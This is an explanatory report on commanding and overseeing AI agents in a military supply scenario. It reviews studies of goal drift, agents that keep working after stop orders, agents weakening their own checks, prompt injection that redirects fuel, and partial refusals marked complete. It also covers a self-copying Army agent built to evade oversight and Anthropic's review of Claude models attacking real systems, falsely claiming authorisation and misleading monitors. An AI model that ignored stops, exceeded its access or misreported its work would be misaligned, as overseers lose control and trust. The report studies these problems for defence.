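An agent may gradually stop pursuing its assigned goal before anyone changes its orders, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails from investors and staff that put pressure on it to do the opposite, though none of them ordered it to switch.

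The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the drift score was 0.2. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the instructions said only that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Calling profit the "one and only goal" as well reduced drift significantly in every model.

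In another test, agents pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to the original one. The longer they had spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted. Arike and colleagues scored inaction separately, such as when an agent bought the right shares after returning to the original goal but kept the wrong ones it already held. C's agent would make a similar mistake if it stopped sending fuel to Crossing 3 but left 30,000 litres reserved for the crossing.

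Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same pressure, they showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But several drifted when they took over a simulation in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In the longest test, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old shares.

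When a command replaces an agent's model during an operation, the new model would normally receive the old agent's whole record, including its bad habits. It is probably safer to give the new model a fresh statement of the current order and a list of work in progress that an officer has checked.

Menon and colleagues also tested what agents do when their standing instructions set profit as the goal and the user's next message tells them to cut emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the standing instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Either behaviour could be wrong for B, because an agent should ignore a supplier who contradicts the commander's order but comply when the commander cancels it.

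In a further test, the researchers rewrote the standing instructions after 15 rounds without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one, as did a version of Claude that reasons in text before acting. B should therefore change the standing instructions and also send a message announcing the change.

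### Changing the goal in mid-task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied agents working on copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. They interrupted 165 tasks with a message that added, corrected or withdrew a detail, by default about 60 per cent of the way through. When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, met the final request in about 55 per cent of tasks, and Mistral Large 3, the weakest, did so in about 23 per cent. Success rates levelled off after about ten actions, so an officer who sees no sign by then that the agent is following the new order should step in.

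*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 web tasks. It sent each change when the agent reached a defined stage, such as seeing its first search results, so that slow and fast agents received it at comparable points. Each model responded appropriately to between 67 and 69 per cent of changes, but the agents completed only 28 to 43 per cent of tasks in full. The completion rates do not measure steerability alone, because many tasks were hard even without changes and sending the requirements in stages had mixed effects.

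Some changes were conditional, like "use Crossing 1 if the road is dry". On the harder set of tasks, three of the five models scored lowest on these. B's commander can avoid this by having someone check the road first, then sending an order without the condition.

Zhang and colleagues got better results when they rewrote the instructions as one up-to-date request and left the browser as it was. Resetting it made results worse. For B, this favours reissuing the complete order with Crossing 1 in it over adding "as before, but Crossing 1" to a long record. It also favours keeping the list of trucks C has already loaded.

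### Asking an agent to stop

An order to stop is easier to understand than a change of plan, but an agent may still finish its task instead of obeying. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents run a routine health check on a computer and sent an order to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini finished the check in all 40 runs, even though they acknowledged the order in all 20 runs where it arrived as an ordinary message. They never mentioned it when it appeared in the output of a command. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in command output.

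Those models are old, and current ones stop far more often. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent could check the request's signature before responding. Failure rates on the three sets of tasks ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

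Some agents continued after the signature check had confirmed the request, often because they put the task first or had nearly finished it. Kimi K3 once received an order to stop because its budget was running out, and it responded by trying to finish the repair more quickly. On two of the three sets, most agents that failed to stop issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that checks only for refusals would miss most of these failures.

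In a smaller set of runs without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Agents also made the opposite error, obeying stop requests that the researchers had hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, and Fable 5 for one. An enemy who cannot redirect B's fuel might therefore still halt it, so B's stop orders need signatures, and ordinary software should check them.

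An agent stops more reliably when the model does not make the decision. Munirathinam put software around the agent that checked for the halt signal and ended the control loop. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas agents that decided for themselves stopped in 28 of 120. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that cancelling a credential or cutting a connection also works whatever the model writes, because the surrounding program carries out every action. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that agents have sometimes evaded or weakened the checks on their own behaviour, so the agent must have no access to the software that stops it.

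### How a cancelled order survives

Stopping B's operations agent does not stop the work it has handed to other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where someone shuts down a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running unsupervised. A stop signal should pass automatically from parent to sub-agent, and before each important action, every agent should check that its principal still wants it done.

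Stored permissions cause a similar problem. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a network with eight gateways, which are programs that admit or refuse agents' calls to tools. They cut the connection between one of two relays and its four gateways, then withdrew a permission. Both relays acknowledged the withdrawal and stored it, but the four disconnected gateways kept using the old permission. In each of 30 repetitions, 112 of the next 225 calls took effect, although the sender had proof that the withdrawal had reached the relays.

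The figure follows from the layout, since the fault cut off half the gateways, and it does not measure how often such faults occur. It does show why confirmation of a cancellation should come from the depot gate. C's headquarters might acknowledge B's cancellation while the software at the gate still has the old permission. Someone should also check that the trucks have not moved.

A cancelled order can also remain in an agent's memory. Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it so that people can look up the history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored a withdrawn rule and its replacement in five such systems, then asked agents to make a decision on the matter the rules covered. Two systems, one of them with its usual filter switched off, returned the withdrawn rule every time and ranked it above the new one. Agents using these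 two systems acted on the old rule in 43 per cent of 1,620 trials.

Telling the agents to disregard outdated rules only reduced this to 37 per cent, because nothing in the text showed which rule was outdated. When software removed withdrawn entries before the agents read the text, no agent acted on the old rule. Questioning an agent is a weaker safeguard. *STALE* (2026) found that agents can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the update, so B's officer may get the right answer about Crossing 1 from an agent that keeps sending fuel to Crossing 3.

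A cancellation can also stop work that another command still needs. Suppose another command, D, has separately asked C for the same trucks to carry water on the way back. If B cancels, D's request still stands. Under *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing authority across organisations, B would name the exact grant it is withdrawing, and any agent with another valid source of authority would stay active.

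### How long a cancellation takes

B's cancellation has to pass from B's operations agent to its supply sub-agent, then to C's logistics agent, and then to C's transport agent. That makes three handoffs. Suppose each receiving agent checks for updates every five minutes. In the worst case, the news reaches each agent just after it has checked, so the total delay is

3 × 5 = 15 minutes

The delay averages 7.5 minutes if the agents check at unrelated times. If B cancels at 0250 and the trucks leave at 0300, the cancellation arrives too late about one time in six.

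B and C can shorten the delay with permissions that expire after two minutes unless B's software renews them. C's software checks the permission before each action. A sub-agent's permission cannot outlast its parent's, so extra handoffs add no delay. Two minutes after B stops renewing the permissions, no agent can start anything new on B's behalf.

| | Updates every five minutes | Two-minute permissions |
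|---|---|---|
| Longest delay | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Messages per agent, 0100 to 0600 | 60 checks | 150 renewals |
| If the link fails for ten minutes | Work continues, even on a cancelled order | All work stops for eight to ten minutes |

The drawback, as with any short-lived credential, is that a broken link also halts work B still wants. How long a permission should last therefore depends on the act. C could load trucks under a permission that lasts an hour and require a fresh one at the gate.

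B can also send the cancellation directly to all the agents at once, which takes seconds when the links work, with expiry as the backup. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that a system set a time limit for each withdrawal of authority, report the agents it cannot reach and call in a person if the limit passes. With a two-minute limit, B's duty officer would telephone the depot at 0252.

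Neither method stops an act that has already begun. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a system that withdraws authority must also deal with the work it has already allowed. An immediate halt could be the worst choice for a convoy on an exposed bridge. C should define a safe stopping point for each long act, such as the next covered parking area, and have the drivers check in there. C's commander then decides where the trucks go next.

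### Approval, veto or preset limits

People can approve each action, watch the agent and veto actions they dislike, or set limits in advance. If approval is required, the agent waits until an officer gives it. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless an officer objects in time, even if the officer was too busy to notice it. Preset limits don't slow the agent down or require a communications link, but they only work for situations that somebody foresaw. For example, a limit of 30,000 litres to Crossing 3 would still allow a delivery there after the northern force has left.

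Major General Kinney's test, which DefenseScoop reported, helps commanders choose among these controls. Under the test, a person can supervise reversible work but must approve irreversible acts. In the fuel case, C could set limits in advance on reserving fuel, let an officer veto loading and require a person's approval for departure.

An act can be reversible in principle and still do harm before anyone reverses it. Fuel sent to the wrong crossing can be brought back, but not by 0600. A message that reveals C's reserve can't be taken back once an enemy has read it, even though it moves no trucks. Small reversible acts can also add up, as when a dozen minor requests empty the reserve overnight. A better test is whether C can undo the act, together with the others that night, before they cause harm.

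Army Cyber Command is gradually loosening its limits on AI agents. In October 2026, its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described daily and weekly decisions about which tasks an agent may do alone and which a person should still check (MeriTalk, 2026). The agents' roles now extend to defending and attacking networks, but for now a person remains in the loop for all of their work. Eubank did not give an error rate that would determine whether a task needs a person's check.

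The Army's Project Griffin relies more on preset limits. It aims to build agents that detect intruders on Army networks and respond within parameters people have set. The Army received more than 100 submissions and chose two companies for the first awards.

Removing human checks in steps makes sense because each step produces evidence for the next. But an agent's record under supervision can look better than its own performance, because the people who checked the agent also corrected it. Before the command removes a check, it should count the errors those people caught as the agent's errors. It should also restore the check when a supplier changes the model.

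### How many agents one person can supervise

Approval and veto both depend on someone having time to look. Richard and colleagues review research on people who oversee several vehicles or robots, which found that performance declines under time pressure. They give no safe number of agents per person. A rough upper limit comes from the workload. If each agent needs r decisions an hour and each decision takes m minutes, one officer can supervise at most

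60 / (r × m)

agents. With four decisions an hour at three minutes each, the limit is five agents, and the officer has no time for anything else. If the pace doubles during an attack, the limit falls to two. Richard and colleagues point out that the agents' output sets the officer's workload, and that the time to intervene is shortest when operations are fastest. B could reverse this by having software hold new proposals once a certain number are waiting, though the held requests may then arrive late.

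In the research reviewed, more automation usually lowers workload and improves routine performance, but people then notice failures later and recover from them less well. The time available to step in is often a better predictor than experience of how well someone takes over. Giving the duty officer five minutes instead of one could therefore help more than finding a more senior officer. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

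Officers can also start approving recommendations out of habit. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise when a system becomes more reliable and also when people stop looking closely, so a high rate could mean either. They recommend recording how often officers reject a recommendation, and why. Comparing that record with a later audit can show whether officers missed errors. For example, if the audit finds that 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the officer rejected only five in total, at least 15 wrong ones got through. B could also insert a few faulty requests during exercises and count how many the officer catches.

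### What the model itself contributes

Outside software can stop an agent, but doing so may leave the work half done. If developers have trained the model to accept a stop, the agent can take the last step needed for safety and list what remains unfinished before stopping.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of such rules for its own models in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The code comes first, then the policies of the organisation that runs the model, then the user's instructions. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking a rule. Under a similar rule, an agent that could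 not get 40,000 litres without going around C's limit would report the shortfall instead.

Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft, so it shows what the company wants rather than how its models behave. Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. It also asked the public how the code should handle systems of several agents. This matters to B and C because an agent may receive a stop order from someone other than its own principal.

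A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing a lawful military request. Microsoft's draft code prohibits models from helping with offensive cyber operations or with making or modifying weapons, and the organisation that runs the model cannot override this. A model that followed the code would refuse to help an Army cyber unit attack a network, even if the unit had a lawful order. No public study appears to have measured how often current models refuse lawful military requests, so a command has to test this on its own tasks.

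Making a model more likely to stop can also make it stop when it should continue. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical work in stages. Some stages had failed, and the agent should have stopped there. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82 to 67 per cent. Most of the other models still missed more than half of the necessary stops.

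B should therefore test lawful orders and stop orders together. A plain refusal is easier to handle than a partial one, because software can pass the request to an officer at once. A partial refusal could do more harm. If B asks for fuel and ammunition, and the agent leaves out the ammunition but marks the request complete, B's staff may not find out until the trucks arrive.

### Agents designed to report as little as possible

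One Army programme would deliberately give up much of this control. ECHOTRIBBLE is Army Cyber Command's plan for agents that enter an enemy's network, find their targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and delete themselves afterwards. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes the plan, based on documents that the news site The Intercept uncovered. The agents are supposed to work with minimal human oversight, report back as little as possible and hide any transmissions they must make.

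The silence protects the agent, because any transmission could give it away. But an agent that rarely transmits cannot confirm an order, and if it also rarely listens, it may never receive a cancellation. A stop order also has to reach every copy of the agent. The same command keeps a person in the loop for all the work of its present agents, which would be impossible with these agents once they had gone silent.

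Operators would have to set controls before launch. They can set triggers that determine what the agents attack and where. They could also limit the number of copies and give each one an expiry time it cannot extend. Experts told The Intercept that the agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target, so the limits would have to cover the route too. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists, and Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage.

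Letting the copies expire would be a slow substitute for a stop order. If each copy lasts 48 hours and a ceasefire begins one hour after launch, the copies could keep attacking for another 47 hours.

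## Working out what an agent was trying to do

Commanders can stop an agent without learning why it acted as it did. Suppose B's commander has given first priority to 12,000 litres of fuel for the ambulances. At 0130, B's operations agent changes its request and asks C to send the first trucks to a tank company at Crossing 3. C complies, and by morning the ambulances are nearly out of fuel. The senior commander over B and C sends an officer to find out why.

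The officer has to find out which agent acted, whose purpose the action served and what goal best explains the agent's behaviour. The answers can involve different parties. The signatures may show that B's operations agent sent the message. If an enemy planted text that prompted the change, the message served the enemy's purpose. But the agent may still have been pursuing its own commander's goal of holding Crossing 3 if the planted text falsely reported an attack there.

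Sometimes no single agent is responsible for what a group does. Richard and colleagues note that a group of agents can produce behaviour that nobody can trace to one member.

### What it means for software to intend something

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, even something that no longer exists. In everyday speech, doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. A table of fuel stocks has intentionality only in the philosophers' sense, because it is about fuel but isn't trying to do anything. The officer needs to know what the agent was trying to do, and there are several accounts of what acting on purpose involves.

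The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes intention as commitment to a plan. People who intend to deliver fuel by 0600 look for ways to do it, turn down tasks that would get in the way, and do not reconsider every few minutes. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed a similar idea in formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their account, a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. A weaker version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds.

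On this view, the officer should look for persistence. If C had refused and B's agent had then asked another depot to supply the tanks, that would suggest commitment. The account suits programs that store their plans explicitly, but a language model can write a plan into its record and then do something else. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, add that such frameworks usually take intention as given and are hard to combine with systems that learn from data.

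Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" requires less knowledge of the machine. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do, and keeps the description if it predicts well. People play against chess programs this way, assuming the program is trying to win. The officer can therefore discuss what B's agent wanted without deciding whether it has a mind. But two different goals can predict the same behaviour equally well.

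Ward and colleagues offer a causal test. Let *a* be what the agent did, *a′* something else it could have done, and *o* an outcome of *a*. The agent intended *o* if

value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* when *o* is guaranteed anyway

where the values are those the agent itself expects. If the agent acted for several reasons at once, *o* is the smallest set of outcomes that meets the condition. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to collect it. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so its loss was a side effect.

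The same test applies to the fuel. Suppose the tank company were certain to get fuel elsewhere. If B's agent would then supply the ambulances first, it intended to fuel the tanks. Leaving the ambulances without fuel was probably a side effect, because the agent would gain nothing from it.

Nobody can read an agent's preferences directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour. An investigator fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user medical help.

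However, the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. An investigator who changes one input therefore has to consider what else the change reveals to the agent.

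### Defining messages by intentions or by promises

Designers of older agent languages built beliefs and intentions into the meaning of each message. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a DARPA-sponsored project in the early 1990s. Its developers defined messages such as "tell" and "ask" partly by what the sender and receiver know, believe and want. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996, used a stricter logic. Under its standard, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content and intends the receiver to believe it too.

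Munindar Singh argued in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that outsiders cannot check an agent's beliefs and intentions, so they cannot tell whether it follows a communication standard that relies on them. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment is something one party owes another under the rules of a group they both belong to, and anyone who can see the messages and the results can check whether it was met.

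Suppose C's agent sends B "30,000 litres by 0600". Under FIPA's definition, the message is proper if C's agent believes it. B would have to look inside C's agent to check this, and a language model has no list of beliefs to check against. Under Singh's approach, C now owes B 30,000 litres, and B can measure what arrives.

Public commitments suit agents from different commands, because B and C can hold each other to promises without revealing how their agents work. For example, B and C could treat the signed reply with a quantity and a delivery time as binding. But a broken commitment shows only that C failed to deliver. C's commander still has to find out why, to decide whether to give clearer orders after a misunderstanding or search the network after an intrusion.

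### Initiative or insubordination

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that reorders priorities across several levels of command as a situation develops. It may do so in response to new intelligence, as its designers intended, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The orders look the same in both cases, so officers at the levels below, who receive new tasks with each change, cannot tell why the priorities changed.

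The change at 0130 is just as ambiguous, because C would receive the same signed request under either of two explanations. One of B's duty officers may have ordered fuel for the tanks after a report of an enemy advance, or the agent may have read "able to hold Crossing 3" as a reason to put fighting vehicles before ambulances.

Ward and colleagues discuss an example from the video game CoinRun that shows how to separate such explanations. Researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. The agent reached the coin every time, so it seemed to be trying to collect it, but it could also have been trying to reach the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

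The officer likewise needs a situation in which an ordered change and a misreading would lead to different actions. For example, the officer could rerun B's agent without the report of an enemy advance. An agent responding to the report should put the ambulances first again, while one that had misread the intent should still favour the tanks. According to Richard and colleagues, military testers have no accepted criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift, and the proposed measures are at an early stage.

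### What each kind of evidence can show

B's order log is the quickest place to start. An order at 0120 to supply the tanks first would explain the change at 0130, but an order at 0145 would not. The lack of a logged order is weaker evidence, because officers give orders by telephone and may forget to record them. The delegation chain shows who gave the agent its authority but not why it used that authority as it did.

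Source records show what the agent had read before it changed the request. They can narrow the search to a few reports, but an agent may read a passage and ignore it. Engineers can test whether a passage mattered by replaying the decision with only that input changed. Suppose B's engineers restore the agent's record as it stood at 0129, then run the agent 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it. If the agent puts the tanks first in 18 runs with the passage and 2 without, the passage very probably influenced the decision.

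Replay can also keep investigators from blaming a step that only carried out an earlier decision. The message to C at 0130 may be such a step, even though it looks like the point of failure. *Causal Agent Replay* gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Blaming the step that issued the refund would leave the agent vulnerable to planted instructions.

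Replay is possible only if B has kept the same model version, instructions and memory. C cannot run a replay alone because it sees only the messages. Before connecting their agents, the two commands should agree on how long to keep these records and who may run a replay.

The officer can also ask the agent why it changed the request. The answer may suggest what to check next, but it is weak evidence by itself. The model writes its explanation afterward from its record, and a plausible reason may not be the one that produced the action. If the agent cites a passage in A's report, the officer can rerun the agent without that passage and see whether it still changes the request.

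### How often investigators find the right agent and step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They looked for the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have turned failure into success. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels before discussing them.

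The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The best method for finding the agent read the whole log at once and was right 53.5 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have averaged about 21 per cent. The best method for finding the step read the log one step at a time and was right 14.2 per cent of the time, little better than the average of about 12 per cent for random guessing. On logs of more than about 90 steps, the models almost never found the step.

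The models did better at finding patterns across many failures. In the largest group of logs from a single system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often. B could therefore learn more from a month of failed requests than from those of a single night.

Failure attribution remains difficult in newer studies. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the agent responsible for a failure much more often than the step where the error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better at the task.

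High scores can also come from quirks in the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 96 per cent of the time on one set of retail tasks. Researchers have since made a much larger collection, Who&When Pro, by inserting known errors into successful runs. It contains 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). But in one part of it, the agents wrote no reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). Before buying a tool to find such errors, B should ask how it compares with a rule this simple.

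A more demanding test is whether a diagnosis leads to a repair. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step in a failed run, then reruns the rest or predicts the result. It found a validated repair for 42.7 per cent of failed runs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had 13 current models diagnose 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from that step five times. The researchers subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action, to correct for lucky second attempts.

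The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant. There were five failures that no model could repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was at fault but ranked eighth at repairing failures. Even if several AI investigators blame the same step, B still has reason to test the repair.

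GPT-6.1 Sol was also better at diagnosing a failure afterwards than at preventing one. Its repairs were worth 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed, but only 30.6 when it had to step in during the run without knowing how it would end.

Canale and Soulis could restore the retailer's data exactly, but B cannot put fuel back into the trucks and repeat the night. Their method credits any correction that works, even if the original cause lies elsewhere. All these studies are about finding where a run went wrong, so a tool could correctly trace the failure to B's operations agent without showing whether an enemy had planted the text the agent read.

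### Weighing three explanations

The officer can use Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence, multiplying the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then scaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. In this example, which uses invented figures, past changes of priority suggest a 90 per cent chance that somebody ordered this change, an 8 per cent chance that the agent misread the intent it was given, and a 2 per cent chance that an enemy compromised the agent.

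The officer searches the log and finds no matching order. The chance of this is 5 per cent if somebody ordered the change, and 90 per cent under either of the other explanations. Multiplying each explanation's earlier probability by the chance of finding no order gives 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for an ordered change, 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 for a misreading and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for a compromise. Dividing each product by their total, 0.135, gives the new probabilities.

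The officer then finds that the agent had read a passage on an unverified web page that urged sending fuel to the tanks. The chance of finding such a trace is 5 per cent if the change was ordered, 10 per cent if it came from a misreading and 80 per cent if the agent was compromised.

| Explanation | Before the evidence | After finding no order | After also finding outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
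| Ordered change | 90% | 33% | 9% |
| Misreading | 8% | 53% | 30% |
| Compromise | 2% | 13% | 60% |

Compromise has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely. But this depends heavily on the assumed numbers:

| Assumption changed | Ordered change | Misreading | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 30% | 60% |
| Half of all real orders never reach the log | 51% | 16% | 33% |
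| Compromise starts at 0.5%, ordered change at 91.5% | 17% | 55% | 28% |
| Similar outside text turns up most nights (70%, 70% and 80%) | 33% | 52% | 15% |

Each of these changes makes a different explanation most likely. B can improve the estimates by checking how many telephone orders its staff fail to log and how often the agent reads similar text on ordinary nights. The rate of compromise is harder to estimate, because B may never discover a successful attack.

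The calculation also assumes that the two findings are independent under any given explanation, but an intruder who could plant text might also delete or forge an order. It also omits mixed cases, such as planted text that caused the agent to misread its intent. The officer should not accuse an enemy on a 60 per cent result like this. But even a 15 per cent chance of compromise justifies suspending the agent and having people handle its requests by telephone until the replay is finished.

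### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed attempt to judge the intent of real agents. It covered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected.

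Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while describing the internet in its written reasoning as a simulation. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of real systems in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could therefore recognise the evidence,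 but interpreted it differently while working on the task.

The researchers also edited the record and reran the model. At one decision point, they strengthened the signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed near 45 per cent. If its belief in a simulation had been the main reason for its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them more. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped every attempt to upload the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload it.

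Claude Opus 4.7 behaved similarly for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered the company. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. When a notice denying permission was added, the model touched the company's system in about 23 per cent of runs, down from about 69 per cent. The edited reruns therefore distinguished two explanations that could not be told apart from the attacks alone.

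A third model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. B's officer should therefore be cautious about judging an agent's character from one good or bad decision.

Questioning the models gave less stable results. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note. In 75 per cent of cases, Opus 4.7 at first said that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. These results are a good reason to check such reasoning and answers against reruns.

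Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool found a signal in the model's internal activity that they were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that they had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It did not settle whether Mythos 5 had in some sense known that the network was real, even though it had the full record and could rerun the model as often as it liked. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and it relied on other models to grade many of the results. It has given METR, an independent organisation that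 evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

The models' explanations misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it saw only the actions. B's officer should therefore review what the agent did before reading its explanation of why.

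## Assigning responsibility across commands, suppliers and allies

An investigation can show why B's agent acted as it did without settling who is responsible for the result. Suppose the weak bridge at Crossing 3 collapses under C's first tanker and the driver dies. A's staff sent no trucks, B's staff relied on a friendly report, and C's staff filled a valid request. Unless the three commands have divided responsibility beforehand, each can blame the other two.

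### What commanders answer for

Command responsibility has two meanings. Inside an armed force, commanders answer to their superiors for whatever their command does or fails to do. In the law of war, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The legal rule assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime, which software cannot do, so it is unclear how far the rule covers harm that an agent causes and nobody intended. The collapsed bridge was an accident, so the wider military meaning matters more here.

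American policy keeps responsibility with people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an agent cannot be part of it. A Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

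Neither statement helps to choose among three chains of command. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a single accountability chain of operators, designers and commanders, supported by a continuous archive of what the system did and what people told it. Nobody could then drop out of the chain, but if everyone answers for everything, each person may expect somebody else to act. For A, B and C, a more workable rule is that each commander answers for what that command could have checked:

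| What the investigation finds | Who answers first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent presented a guess about the bridge as an observation | Commander A | Only A had the drone film |
| A marked the guess as low confidence, and B's agent dropped the mark | Commander B | B changed the message |
| The mark reached C, and C sent tankers anyway | Commander C | C had the warning and controlled the trucks |
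| Every agent worked as approved, but nobody had required a bridge check | The senior commander who approved the connection | The gap lay between the commands |

Each commander answers to his or her own superiors. B cannot discipline anyone at C, so B can only complain to the senior commander or disconnect.

### What Pentagon rules cover

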